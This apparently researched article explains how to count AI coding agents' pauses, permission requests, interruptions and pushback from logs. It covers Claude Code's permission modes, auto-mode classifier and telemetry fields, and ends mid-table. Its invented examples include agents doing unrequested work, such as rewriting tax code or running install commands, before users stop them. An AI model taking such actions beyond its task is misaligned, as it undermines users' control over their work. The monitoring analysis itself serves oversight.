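# Agent-initiated pauses and permission requests as a measure of AI agent autonomy

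## What counts as an agent-initiated pause

An agent-initiated pause occurs when an AI agent stops its work to ask a person for input. The agent may need to know which of two designs the user prefers, or need approval before it deletes a file. Companies that build agents and researchers who study them count these pauses in usage logs as one sign of how much autonomy an agent exercises. An agent that works for an hour without consulting anyone looks more autonomous than one that checks in every minute.

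Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which read, write and run software for a developer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample of about a million agent actions in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Findings about coding agents may not apply to agents that do other work, partly because a developer can test code before relying on it.

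### How a tool-using agent works

A language model alone produces only text. An agent combines a model with tools, such as a file reader or a command line, and a program called the harness, which operates those tools. The model writes a request for an action, and the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. Each of these actions is a tool call.

Anthropic illustrates the cycle with a request to fix some failing tests. The model requests the command that runs the tests, and the harness returns three failures. The model then requests the two relevant files, edits the code and reruns the tests, which pass. Finally, it writes a short report with no tool call, and the harness ends the loop. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the Copilot harness as "purely mechanical" because it runs whatever the model requests and calls the model again, while the model decides when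 to stop.

A turn is everything the agent does between a user message and the point where it hands control back, and a session is a series of turns in one conversation. Anthropic and GitHub both use "turn" more narrowly in their developer documentation, for a single pass through the loop, so the test-fixing example is four turns in their sense and one in the wider sense used here. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* also uses the wider sense, with a turn beginning at the user's input and ending when the model finishes or the user interrupts. A Codex user can also add instructions to a running turn without ending it.

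Before a tool call runs, the harness checks it against a set of rules. The permission mode is the setting that decides which calls go ahead without a prompt to the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six for Claude Code:

- Manual mode lets the agent read files in the project folder and prompts the user before most edits, commands and network access.
- The "accept edits" mode also lets file edits and common file operations through.
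- Plan mode is for exploring code before any change to it.
- Auto mode passes actions to a second model, a classifier, which reviews them in the user's place.
- The "don't ask" mode refuses nearly every call that would otherwise prompt.
- The "bypass permissions" mode runs almost everything.

Codex has a comparable setting called the approval policy. OpenAI pairs it with a sandbox, which limits where the agent's commands can write and whether they can reach the network. Some policies let the agent ask the user for approval to go beyond those limits.

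### The ways a turn can stop

Some stops end the turn, and nothing happens until the user writes again. Others suspend the turn, which resumes once the user responds.

| Stop | Effect on the turn | Cause | Agent-initiated pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion stop | Ends it | The model considers the task done | No |
| Clarification question in prose | Ends it | The model's choice | Yes |
| Clarification question through a question tool | Suspends it | The model's choice | Yes |
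| Request to approve a plan | Suspends it | The model submits a plan, and the harness requires approval | Yes |
| Permission request | Suspends it | The harness's rule, applied to a tool call the model requested | Yes |
| User interruption | Ends it | The user | No |
| Technical stop | Ends it | A limit or a fault | No |

A completion stop and a question in prose look the same to the harness. The Agent Client Protocol, a shared standard for messages between agents and the applications that display them, has a stop reason for a turn in which the model finishes responding without requesting more tools. That stop reason applies to both "All tests pass" and "Which database should I use?", which differ only in their wording.

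An agent pauses explicitly when it calls a tool for asking the user questions. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes how the Claude Code team built such a tool after finding that users spent too long answering questions in plain text. The team first attached questions to the tool that submits a plan, but this confused the model because the answers could contradict the plan. It then specified a text format for questions, which the model did not produce reliably. The version that worked is a tool the model can call at any point. It shows a dialog with one to four multiple-choice questions and blocks the agent's loop until the user answers. Anthropic notes that users can set a timeout, after which an unanswered question closes and the agent proceeds on its own judgment, so an explicit question does not guarantee human input.

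Plan approval has several causes. The user has usually chosen plan mode, the model marks the plan as ready, and the harness shows the prompt. Anthropic classes plan approval with permission prompts, which is sensible because the user is allowing or refusing a specific step, not supplying missing information.

A technical stop happens when an agent reaches a cap on passes through its loop, reaches a spending limit or crashes. In the test-fixing example, a cap of two passes would have stopped the agent before it edited anything. A person then has to restart the work, but this doesn't count as an agent-initiated pause because the agent never requested input. Refusals are harder to classify. The Agent Client Protocol lists an agent's refusal to continue alongside token limits and errors, although a refusal can be the model's own decision. A refusal still isn't an agent-initiated pause, because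 a model that declines a task isn't waiting for an answer.

Pushback differs from all of these. It is a user message, sent after a turn has ended, that corrects or rejects the agent's work or reports a failure in it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of logged sessions from open-source developers, counts pushback separately from interruptions, which cut the agent off while it is still working.

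### What belongs to the settings and what to the model

When a model decides to edit a file, the user sees a permission request in Manual mode. In "accept edits" mode the edit happens without a request, and in auto mode the classifier does any checking. The number of permission requests therefore depends on the mode, even when the model makes the same decision. Codex works the same way. OpenAI describes approval policies ranging from one that prompts before any command outside a trusted set to one that never prompts, and a further setting can send eligible prompts to a reviewer agent instead of the user. Users also change the rules as they work. When a Claude Code user approves a call, the application can save a rule so that matching calls skip the prompt next time.

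Default settings can affect the number of permission requests as much as users' individual choices do. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action manually. According to its current documentation, auto mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions from version 2.1.283 onward. The number of permission requests could fall sharply across that change even if the model stayed the same.

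The model has some influence on the number of permission requests, because it chooses which tool calls to attempt. A model that searches with read-only commands will trigger fewer requests than one that accesses the network. But the model does not choose whether a given call needs approval, so a permission request is weak evidence that it was uncertain or cautious.

A clarification question is better evidence because no rule forces the model to ask instead of guessing and carrying on. But the product also affects how often the model asks. The Claude Code team prompted the model to use the question tool, especially in plan mode, and the tool is not available to subagents, the helper agents that handle parts of a task for the main agent. Copilot's autopilot mode discourages questions. If the model stops without marking the task complete, GitHub's harness inserts a message telling it to continue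 and settle open questions itself. An agent in that mode may ask very little, regardless of how often the same model would ask elsewhere.

Preventing one kind of pause can also lead to another. When the harness denies a tool call, the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. That report may well end in a request for help, which would appear in the log as a question in prose. A looser setting would have produced a permission request or no pause at all.

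### A labelled session

In an invented session, a developer opens a coding agent in plan mode and asks it to add discount codes to an online shop's checkout.

1. The agent reads the code, then uses its question tool to ask whether customers may combine several codes. The developer picks "one per order". This is a clarification question through a tool, and the model caused it.
2. The agent submits a plan. The developer approves it, and the session switches to a mode that prompts before edits. This is a request to approve a plan.
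3. The agent tries to edit the checkout file. The harness shows a prompt, and the developer allows this edit and all later ones. This is a permission request, and the harness's rule caused it.
4. The agent starts to rewrite the tax calculation, which nobody requested, and the developer presses the stop key. This is a user interruption. The first turn ends here.
5. The developer tells the agent to leave the tax code alone and continue. Some minutes later the agent ends its turn with the message "The database still holds last year's vouchers. Should they keep working?" This is a clarification question in prose, and the model caused it.
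6. The developer answers yes. The agent finishes the work and writes: "Done. Shall I also update the tests?"

The last stop is hard to label. It contains a question, and what the agent does next depends on the reply. But the discount codes work, so the original request is fulfilled even if the developer never replies. The better label is a completion stop with an offer attached, because the agent needs the answer only to start a new task. If the developer had originally asked for discount codes with updated tests, part of the task would be unfinished and the message would be a real pause. The pause would be unnecessary, though, because the developer had already asked for the tests.

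Software cannot settle such cases from the form of the message. Counting question marks will record a pause, while counting only calls to the question tool will miss both this message and the voucher question. In Copilot, the model can signal that a task is complete, separately from the signal that the loop has ended. This completion signal would help, but GitHub warns that the model may skip it in ordinary interactive use.

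Excluding the last stop, the session contains four agent-initiated pauses, two of which are clarification questions. If the developer had skipped plan mode and accepted edits from the start, stops 2 and 3 would not have occurred, and the same model would have done the same work with two pauses instead of four.

### Why pauses serve as a sign of autonomy

Anthropic uses "autonomy" informally for the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. When a model stops to ask, it gives a person a decision it could have made itself, so Anthropic describes Claude as limiting its own autonomy by asking. Questions also affect Anthropic's main measure of autonomy, turn length, which is the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Each extra question therefore tends to shorten the measured stretch of independent work.

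The same study gives two reasons for caution. A footnote describes stopping to ask as "itself a form of agency", since the model has decided for itself to consult someone. An agent that never asks because its instructions forbid questions is hardly more self-directed. The study also treats autonomy as a joint product of the model, the user and the product in a particular deployment. A pause rate therefore describes an agent in use, with its settings and its users, not the model alone. It also doesn't show how many of the pauses were warranted, meaning that the expected benefit of the user's answer outweighed the disruption of interrupting.

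### Pauses per turn, per tool call or per session

A pause rate is the number of agent-initiated pauses divided by a stated base. The choice of base can greatly change how often an agent appears to pause. Baumann and colleagues report 8,601 calls to the question tool in a dataset of 1,996,558 tool calls, more than 229,000 user prompts and almost 18,000 sessions. That is about 4 questions per 1,000 tool calls, just under 4 per 100 prompts, and roughly 48 per 100 sessions. These figures are only illustrative, because they pool several coding agents and leave out questions asked in prose. The agent seems almost never to ask when questions are counted per tool call, but seems to ask in about every other session when they are counted per session, although that average doesn't show how the questions cluster.

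The choice of base determines what the rate measures. Tool calls suit permission requests because each request concerns one specific call, so the rate is the share of actions that needed a person's consent. Turns suit clarification questions because a turn corresponds roughly to one user instruction. Sessions come closest to measuring the burden on the user over a whole piece of work, but they vary enormously in length, and longer sessions offer more occasions to ask.

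Questions per turn and questions per tool call can even move in opposite directions, so whether a newer agent appears to consult its user more or less can depend on the denominator. Suppose an agent makes 10 tool calls per turn and asks one question every 20 turns, and a newer version makes 40 tool calls per turn and asks one question every 10 turns. The rate per turn doubles, from 5 to 10 questions per 100 turns, while the rate per tool call halves, from 5 to 2.5 questions per 1,000 calls.

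A rate per turn can mean the average number of pauses per turn or the share of turns with at least one pause. The discount-code session had four pauses in three turns, an average of 1.3 per turn, but three of them fell in the first turn, so only two of the three turns contained a pause. Published figures may use either measure, and the two are not interchangeable.

The available data sometimes determine which base a measure can use. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product, but cannot reliably join separate requests to its public API into sessions. It therefore analyses individual tool calls for API traffic, which gives agents that take many small steps more weight in the results than agents that do the same job in a few.

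## How pauses and permission requests are recorded

Claude Code can report its activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending usage and performance data from software to a monitoring system. An organisation that switches this on can receive three kinds of data. Metrics are running totals, such as the number of sessions. Events are log records of single occurrences. Traces consist of spans, which are timed records of an operation such as a tool call, with smaller operations nested inside. Anthropic's *Monitoring* documents the fields in each, so readers can work out which pauses they capture.

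This data goes only to the monitoring system the customer chooses. Anthropic collects its own operational data separately, so its published research might not use the same fields.

### The permission decision event

Claude Code logs a `tool_decision` event each time it decides whether a tool call may run, even when it allows the call without a prompt. The number of these events is therefore close to the number of tool calls. Each event records the tool's name, the outcome ("accept" or "reject") and a `source`, which shows where the decision came from and is needed to pick out the permission requests.

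The field has six values, and their meaning depends on whether the session is interactive. A headless session runs without the interactive screen, often from a script. The Agent SDK is Anthropic's toolkit for building Claude Code into other applications.

| `source` | In an interactive session | In a headless or Agent SDK session |
|---|---|---|
| `config` | Claude Code decided without a prompt, because of a rule, the permission mode, the auto mode classifier, an earlier approval or the safety of the tool itself | The same, and also refusals when a call needed approval and nobody could give it |
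| `hook` | A hook, which is a program attached to Claude Code by the user or organisation, made the decision | The same |
| `user_permanent` | The user approved the call and chose not to see the prompt again for matching calls | That approval and every later call that matches the saved rule |
| `user_temporary` | The user approved the call once or for the rest of the session | That approval and every later call it covers |
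| `user_abort` | The user dismissed the prompt without answering | The same, and also interruptions while a permission request was pending |
| `user_reject` | The user answered "No" | That answer and every call blocked by a deny rule in the user's personal settings |

In an interactive session, the four "user" values count as permission requests. This includes dismissed prompts, because the agent stopped to ask even though it got no answer. A hook's decision doesn't count because a program answered in the user's place.

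The same count is too high for headless and SDK sessions. Suppose a user approves a test command and chooses not to see the prompt again, and the agent then runs the command 30 more times. The user has answered only one prompt. An interactive session logs one `user_permanent` decision and 30 `config` decisions, while an SDK session logs all 31 as `user_permanent`.

The `config` value covers different situations, from reading a harmless file to running a command that a second model has reviewed. From version 2.1.301, Anthropic adds a `classifier_verdict` field to calls sent to the auto mode classifier. The field shows whether the classifier allowed the call, blocked it, gave no usable verdict or could not be reached. This separates reviewed calls from the rest, but no field names the rule or setting behind a refusal.

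An organisation that exports only metrics gets much less information. The one metric for permission decisions covers file edits but not shell commands or network access.

### Waiting time and permission mode

The span for each tool call contains a smaller span, `blocked_on_user`, which times the wait for a permission decision. Despite the name, a person may not be involved. The span can carry any of the six `source` values, and Anthropic notes that `user_abort` can appear when a new message from the user interrupted an auto mode check. Counting these spans would therefore overstate the number of permission prompts.

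The span is more useful for correcting measures of time. The turn duration that Claude Code records includes time spent waiting for the user. If a turn lasts ten minutes and its one permission prompt stays open for seven, the agent worked for three. Without the correction, an agent can look more autonomous because the user was slow to reply. Traces are in beta, and Anthropic warns that span names and attributes may change between releases.

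A `permission_mode_changed` event records the old mode, the new mode and, in most cases, what triggered the change. This can explain why permission requests stop halfway through a session, since the user may have switched to accepting edits automatically. A session that stays in its starting mode produces no such event, so logs from before version 2.1.301 can leave the mode unknown. From that version on, each `tool_decision` event also records the mode that applied to that call.

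### Grouping events into turns

Claude Code gives every user prompt a random identifier, `prompt.id`, and attaches it to all events until the next prompt. Events with the same identifier form a turn in the wide sense used here. Claude Code also logs built-in commands, such as the one that shortens a long conversation, as prompts. Their events need to be removed because these commands don't give the agent a new task.

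Every model response includes a `stop_reason`, which helps to show how the turn ended. The value `tool_use` means that the model requested a tool, so the loop continues, while `end_turn` means that it finished without requesting one. Other values mark refusals and responses that hit a length limit. The value `pause_turn` marks a long response that the harness can resume, but it is easy to misread as a question for the user.

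Claude Code records the stop reason on the span for each model request but not on the matching event. An organisation that doesn't collect traces has to either infer how a turn ended from the last event before the next prompt or store the full text of the model's responses.

### What the logs leave out

A question in prose and a report that the work is finished both end with `end_turn`. Only their text distinguishes them, and Claude Code redacts it by default, recording just its length. An organisation can turn on logging of response text. If it hasn't chosen a setting for responses, Claude Code applies its setting for user prompts, and Anthropic warned in its release notes that organisations already logging prompts would start to receive responses after upgrading.

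Questions the agent asks through the question tool are easier to find, because the log includes the tool's name even when it omits the text. But these calls also go through the permission system. Anthropic directs users to `tool_decision` events for calls to the question tool and to the tool that submits a plan. An answered question may therefore have a "user" value and be mistaken for a permission request unless the analyst filters out the question tool by name.

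Some headless sessions produced no `tool_decision` events at all, according to issue 26059 in Claude Code's public issue tracker. Anthropic now documents how each `source` value behaves in headless sessions, and describes a `tool_decision` event for a headless call that Claude Code refused. This suggests, but doesn't confirm, that Anthropic has fixed the problem. Origin's research on monitoring agents includes a record exported by a headless session in August 2026, but that record is a `tool_result`, a separate event that follows a completed tool call, so it doesn't show whether the session also exported `tool_decision` events.

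Any given version can be tested by checking the tool call identifier in each `tool_result` event, which should match a `tool_decision` event. If the matches are missing, `tool_result` can partly replace them because it repeats the `source` of the decision. Prompts that the user rejected or dismissed can't be recovered this way, because those calls never ran.

A complete log can contain no permission requests even if the agent often needed permission. In a headless run, where nobody can answer a prompt, Claude Code refuses any call that needs permission and records a `config` rejection. In November 2026, Anthropic added a similar setting for interactive sessions, which refuses any call that would have waited on a prompt and lets the turn continue. In both cases, there is no pause because the agent lost access to those actions, not because it became more trusted or more capable.

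The number of prompts also changes with the software version. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), releases in April 2026 stopped prompting for some harmless commands, such as listing files that match a pattern. They also added a feature that searches past sessions for common read-only calls and suggests rules to allow them. A team that upgraded that month could have seen fewer permission requests with the same model and work. Anthropic has also changed how some interruptions are labeled from one version to another.

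Finally, some events are lost before they are recorded. Claude Code sends data in batches, and Anthropic notes that a process killed before it shuts down loses any data it hasn't sent. By default, an SDK application shows no error when an export fails. Lost events lower the count of pauses, and they also distort the pause rate if they come mostly from one kind of session, such as short automated runs.

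### How other systems record pauses

Vaughan's *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* describes a similar event in Codex, `codex.tool_decision`, which records the tool's name, the outcome and whether the decision came from configuration or from the user. The outcome can be approved, denied or aborted, so Codex uses the outcome field to record what Claude Code records through `user_abort`. Codex also records the approval policy and sandbox mode at the start of each session. This is a third-party account and may not match current versions. Vaughan also says that Claude Code does not record tool decisions, but Anthropic's documentation contradicts this.

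Vaughan recommends saving storage by keeping every tool-decision event but only a 10% sample of routine data. That works for security audits but can badly distort a pause rate. If a log keeps all 12 permission requests but only 20 of 200 tool results, dividing requests by results gives 60% instead of 6%. Both counts have to come from data sampled in the same way.

OpenTelemetry also has naming conventions for generative AI, intended to let one query work across products from different companies. Claude Code uses these shared names for the model, the response identifier, the stop reason and the tool call identifier, but its own names for the permission wait and the source of the decision. An analyst who queries only the shared names can therefore see that the model finished responding, but not that the agent waited for approval.

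Some protocols mark a request for input explicitly. In A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol for passing tasks between agents, a task can be in an "input required" state, which is separate from "completed". This avoids the ambiguity of a prose question if the agent sets the state correctly. However, the input may come from another agent, so this state does not always mean that a person had to intervene.

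MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, has a feature called elicitation, which lets a tool's server request information from the user while the tool is running, for instance through a form. Because the request comes from the server, it isn't evidence of the model's uncertainty or the harness's permission rules, and it needs its own category. The user may not see the request. According to Anthropic, until late October 2026 Claude Code's cloud sessions cancelled such forms without showing them to the user.

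Agents outside coding can use the same fields with different defaults. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for other kinds of work, has the same six `source` values. But Anthropic always includes the text of the user's prompts and labels every Cowork session "non-interactive", even if a person is typing in the app. An analyst who drops non-interactive sessions to remove automated runs would also drop every Cowork session.

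### A counting procedure

The procedure below is for Claude Code, but most of the steps apply to other agents.

1. Separate interactive sessions from headless and SDK sessions. Record the software version and permission mode for each.
2. Check that each `tool_result` has a matching `tool_decision`. If many don't, leave the affected sessions out.
3. Group the events by `prompt.id` and remove groups that contain only a built-in command. The remaining groups are the turns.
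4. Count the `tool_decision` events, once per tool call. Decide whether to include calls by subagents, and keep to that decision. Including them usually adds many calls and so lowers the rate per call.
5. Set aside calls to the question tool and the plan-submission tool.
6. Among the remaining calls, count those with a "user" value. These are the permission requests. Report headless and SDK sessions separately, because the event does not show which calls merely reused an earlier approval.
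7. Count the turns with at least one call to the question tool.
8. If the response text is available, read the final message of every other turn. Count it as a question if the agent needs the answer to finish the task, but not if it offers extra work.
9. Divide permission requests by tool calls, and turns with a question by all turns. State whether prose questions are included.

An invented log shows how much these decisions matter. It covers interactive sessions with 20 turns and 200 tool calls, and its `tool_decision` events have these sources:

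| `source` | Events | Of which question-tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| `config` | 180 | 0 |
| `hook` | 6 | 0 |
| `user_temporary` | 9 | 2 |
| `user_permanent` | 2 | 0 |
| `user_reject` | 2 | 0 |
| `user_abort` | 1 | 0 |

Fourteen events have a "user" value. Two are answers to the question tool, which leaves 12 permission requests, or 6% of the 200 tool calls. Without step 5, the result would be 7%.

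The two question-tool calls fall in different turns, so 2 of the 20 turns (10%) contain one. In three of the other 18 turns, the agent's final message includes a prose question that it needs answered before it can continue. Counting those turns brings the total to 5 of 20 (25%).

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permission requests per tool call | 12 ÷ 200 | 6% |
| Turns with a question, tool only | 2 ÷ 20 | 10% |
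| Turns with a question, tool or prose | 5 ÷ 20 | 25% |

All three figures describe the same agent doing the same work. An organisation using the default redaction could calculate 6% and 10% but not 25%, because the redaction would remove the text of the three prose questions.

The type of session affects the count just as much. Suppose the two `user_permanent` approvals covered 30 of the later calls. The interactive log records them under `config`, but an SDK session would log them as `user_permanent`. This would raise the apparent number of permission requests from 12 to 42, or 21% of tool calls, although the user still saw only 12 prompts.

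### Counting tool calls or classifying transcripts

Counting tool calls takes little work, and two analysts who apply the same rules to the same log will get the same count without reading what the user or agent wrote. But the count depends on how the agent asks. If an update led the model to use the question tool for the three prose questions, the tool-only rate would rise from 10% to 25% even though the agent asked just as often. A trend in question-tool calls can therefore reflect a change in the product rather than in how often the agent asks.

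The alternative is to have a language model read transcripts and label how each turn ended. The model can find questions written in prose, tell a necessary question from an optional offer, and apply the same definition to agents that have no question tool. But it will make mistakes, and they may not cancel out.

Suppose the invented log were 100 times larger, with 2,000 turns. The question tool appears in 200 of them, and 300 of the remaining 1,800 end in a prose question. A classifier that finds 90% of the real prose questions and wrongly flags 10% of the other turns would flag 270 turns correctly and 150 wrongly, for a total of 420 instead of 300. The share of all turns with a question would then be measured as 31% instead of 25%.

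The distortion is greater when questions are rare. If only 30 of the 1,800 turns ended in a prose question, the same classifier would flag 204, almost seven times the true number, and most of those flags would be errors.

An analyst can correct the total if the error rates are known. If the classifier finds a share *s* of real questions, wrongly flags a share *f* of the other turns and flags *F* of *N* turns in total, then:

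estimated number of questions = (*F* − *f* × *N*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

For the larger log, this gives (420 − 0.1 × 1,800) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 300. People have to label a random sample of turns by hand to estimate *s* and *f*. They have to label a new sample when the agent changes, because a new model may phrase its questions differently, and the resulting change in the classifier's accuracy can look like a change in how often the agent asks. The correction fixes only the total and doesn't show which turns the classifier got wrong.

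Agent transcripts also raise privacy concerns because they can contain source code, passwords and customer data. Claude Code can export complete requests and responses. Each request includes the system prompt, the whole conversation so far and the results of tool calls, so Anthropic treats turning on this export as consent to everything the narrower settings would reveal. If the classifier runs on another company's servers, that company receives the text as well.

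Exporting only the agent's responses reveals less, but makes the labels less accurate. The classifier needs the user's original request to tell an optional offer from a needless pause, as with the question about updating the tests in the discount-code session.

Another option is to run the classifier on the developer's own machine, where Claude Code keeps session transcripts, and export only the labels. Anthropic warns that the transcript format can change with any release, and Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, so the analysis may need updating after a release and has to run before the transcripts are deleted. A practical compromise is to count tool calls in every session and classify only a random sample of final messages from users who have consented. This gives an estimate of how many questions the tool-call count misses without analyzing most users' text.

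## Telling an agent's pause from a user's interruption

Pauses and interruptions both stop an agent's work, but frequent pauses suggest that the agent consults its user, while frequent interruptions suggest that the user has to step in. Counting one as the other makes both totals wrong.

The basic rule is to ask who stopped the work first. If the agent was already waiting for input, the stop is an agent-initiated pause, whatever the user does next. If the user halted the agent while it was still working, the stop is a user interruption. If the agent had already ended its turn, a correction from the user is pushback, not an interruption.

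### Cases that strain the rule

When a user dismisses a permission prompt without answering, the event counts as a pause because the harness had already stopped. Claude Code records the dismissal as `user_abort`, which doesn't show whether the user wanted to block one call or abandon the whole task. Later events can help distinguish the two. If the agent sends more requests to the model under the same `prompt.id`, the turn continued.

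A user who answers "No" to a permission prompt is also responding to a pause, so a refusal isn't an interruption even if the work then stops. Claude Code records the refusal as `user_reject`. Users can also type a note on the prompt, according to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A note such as "use the test server instead" is part of the answer, even though it redirects the agent, because the agent had asked and the turn was still open.

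When a user halts the agent while it presents a plan, the rule counts this as a pause, because the agent had submitted the plan and was waiting for approval. This is the hardest case to accept, since the user may see it as an interruption that stopped the agent before it changed any code. In an interactive session, leaving plan mode produces a `permission_mode_changed` event with the trigger `exit_plan_mode`. If no such event follows a plan, the user probably declined the plan or halted the turn.

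A correction typed while the agent is working may not interrupt it. Claude Code can hold the message in a queue, which Anthropic's release notes distinguish from pressing Escape to interrupt. The notes also mention tool calls that finish "after a new message interrupts the turn", so a message can sometimes interrupt the agent. A correction should count as an interruption only if it halted the agent's work. This may be hard to tell from the log because `prompt.id` changes with each new prompt. A message sent mid-turn could therefore split one turn into two, and the first part might look as if it had ended normally.

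A correction counts as pushback rather than an interruption if the user sends it just after the turn ends, so a few seconds can change how it is classified. Baumann and colleagues report that the median Claude Code turn in SWE-chat lasts about 20 seconds. A user who takes 15 seconds to notice a mistake and write a correction will often find that the agent has finished. The log shows when the user sent the message, not when they started typing. A faster agent could therefore receive fewer interruptions and more pushback even if users objected just as often.

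An agent's pause can also lead to a user's interruption. Until July 2026, Claude Code continued by default if the user didn't answer its question dialogs. A user who returned to find it working from a wrong guess might then press the stop key. This sequence should count as one pause and one interruption.

### The change in version 2.1.216

In headless and SDK sessions, an application can handle permission requests with its own code. If the user interrupted the turn while such a request was pending, Claude Code used to record `user_reject`, as though the user had answered "No". From version 2.1.216, it records `user_abort`. *Claude Code v2.1.215 to v2.1.216 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) dates that version to 20 July 2026.

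According to Anthropic's documentation, the same version of Claude Code began recording failed permission requests as `config` instead of `user_reject`. A request can fail because the application returns an invalid result or because the input stream closes before an answer arrives.

The new labels are more accurate, since the user hadn't answered "No" in either case. But they can create a false trend. Suppose an SDK application makes 1,000 permission requests a week, and users approve 900 of them. The other 100 might break down like this:

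| What happened | Requests | Label before 2.1.216 | Label from 2.1.216 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user answered "No" | 60 | `user_reject` | `user_reject` |
| The user interrupted the turn while the request was pending | 30 | `user_reject` | `user_abort` |
| The request failed | 10 | `user_reject` | `config` |

After the upgrade, the measured refusal rate falls from 10% to 6%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. A team could wrongly conclude that the agent now proposes better actions. Dismissed requests also rise from 0 to 30, which could look like growing impatience. The count of permission requests falls from 1,000 to 990 because the four "user" values no longer include the failures.

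If users upgrade gradually, the change may look like a steady decline rather than a sudden step. When half the sessions have upgraded, for example, the measured refusal rate is 8%. Claude Code also leaves the software version out of its metrics by default, which makes the cause harder to find. Anthropic warns of a similar effect from another change. Before version 2.1.222, Claude Code attached the name of an MCP server to too many model requests, so dashboards using that field "show a step down after you upgrade".

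It is safest to start a new data series at version 2.1.216. An analyst who needs the older data can combine `user_reject` and `user_abort`, which removes the effect of the relabelled interrupts. In the example, the combined count still falls from 100 to 90 because the failed requests are now mixed with other `config` decisions. The interrupt change doesn't affect interactive sessions, so their refusals are easier to compare over time.

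Later versions had other attribution errors. Releasebot's copy of the notes for version 2.1.326 lists a fix for background agents that were told the user had refused their tool call when the session had actually ended or the interface had crashed. The notes don't give the `source` value that Claude Code recorded, but an analyst who searched the transcripts for refusals could have counted these as user refusals. The same release fixed a bug in which some refusals by hooks produced no `tool_decision` event. Those refusals aren't pauses, but omitting them undercounts tool calls and so slightly raises the pause rate.

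### How SWE-chat codes interruptions and pushback

SWE-chat identifies interruptions from markers in the transcript, such as the text "Request interrupted by user", which appears among the user's prompts. In one example, a user asked the agent to update a README file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

Counting markers requires no judgment about what the user meant, but it relies on the harness to register the interruption. *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.162*, a copy of one version's release notes, describes a fault in SDK sessions. If the user pressed Escape at the very start of a turn, Claude Code ignored it and the agent kept working. A count of markers would probably miss this attempt to interrupt.

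Pushback has no marker, so Baumann and colleagues use a language model to find it. The model labels each remaining user prompt as correction, rejection, failure report or no pushback, based on the prompt and the conversation before it.

The instructions define a correction broadly. One example, "on second thought, skip the tests", is a change of mind and doesn't imply that the agent made a mistake. Corrections also include messages that supply missing context, so if an agent ends its turn by asking which database to use, the model could label the user's answer as pushback, although the user is only responding to a pause. When uncertain, the model should lean towards pushback if the prompt contains words such as "broken" or "wrong", so it could also mislabel a report of an old bug that the agent didn't cause.

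To test the labels, two of the researchers independently classified 90 prompts. They agreed on 80, or 89%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so Baumann and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers' kappa was 0.83, which implies that about 34% agreement would be expected by chance.

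The researchers then settled their disagreements and added 10 prompts they had labelled together, giving 100 reference labels. The model they chose, Qwen 3.5 9B, matched 67 of them. GPT-5.4 matched 74 but cost much more to run, because every label requires the model to read the whole session up to that point.

The 0.67 accuracy shouldn't be compared directly with the kappa of 0.83, because accuracy makes no adjustment for chance. The closest comparison uses plain percentages:

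| Task | Agreement between the two researchers | Chosen model's agreement with the reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of four labels | 89% | 67% |
| Decide only whether a prompt is pushback | 94% | 79% |

The people therefore agreed with each other on what counts as pushback far more often than the model agreed with them. The simpler yes-or-no task is the relevant one for a total pushback rate, and the model got about 21% of those cases wrong. Unless those errors cancelled out, they would bias the measured rate by up to 21 percentage points.

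The 79% accuracy figure is also uncertain. It is based on 100 reference labels, so sampling error alone is about 8 percentage points either way. The researchers also used those labels to choose among several models and prompt wordings, which tends to make the chosen combination look slightly better than it is. They advise against taking the labels at face value.

The two measures can also count one incident twice. If a user interrupts the agent and then writes "I said the README", the marker counts as an interruption, and the model may also label the message as pushback. Counting both makes sense when counting messages, but a count of incidents should combine them.

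### Plans and questions near the end of a turn

The plan-approval tool was the last tool called in 14.7% of interrupted turns in SWE-chat but made up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often interrupt just as the agent moves from planning to carrying out the plan.

Most of these stops are probably pauses under the rule of who acted first, because the agent was waiting for approval. A few users may have approved the plan and then interrupted before the next tool call. Removing all of these stops from the interruption count would reduce it by about a seventh.

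After the user approves a plan, the agent usually makes more tool calls, so the plan tool tends to come last only when the user stops the work there. A plan may also stay on screen for minutes, which gives the user more time to stop the agent than a file read that takes a moment. The contrast between 14.7% and 0.1% therefore doesn't mean that users reject most plans.

The question tool, by contrast, is rarely the last call in a turn that ends normally. Baumann and colleagues explain that the tool is "non-blocking", meaning a call to it doesn't complete the turn. The agent still waits for an answer, but then makes more tool calls in the same turn, as it did in the discount-code session.

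A count based on how turns end will therefore miss nearly all questions asked through the tool. In the earlier invented log of 20 turns, it would include only the three questions asked in prose (15%) instead of the five turns with a question (25%). If an update moved those three questions into the tool, the count would fall to almost zero.

Anthropic's measure of turn length does stop at each question, so its results aren't directly comparable with SWE-chat's turn lengths.

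### Coding rules

These rules keep the counts of pauses and interruptions separate:

1. Decide whether the agent was working, waiting or finished just before the user acted. If traces are available, check whether a permission request was pending at that moment.
2. Count a pause when the agent starts waiting. Record the user's response separately, for example as approved, answered, refused, dismissed or halted.
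3. Count an interruption only if the user halted work in progress. One press of the stop key is one interruption, even if it stops several subagents.
4. If one agent was waiting while another was working, and the user stopped both, count one pause and one interruption.
5. Count a message as pushback only if it objects to work from a turn that has ended. If that turn ended with a question, a plain answer isn't pushback.
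6. Look for questions anywhere in the turn, not just at the end.

Some cases deserve a category of their own, because putting them in either main count would hide something important:

| Category | What it includes | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
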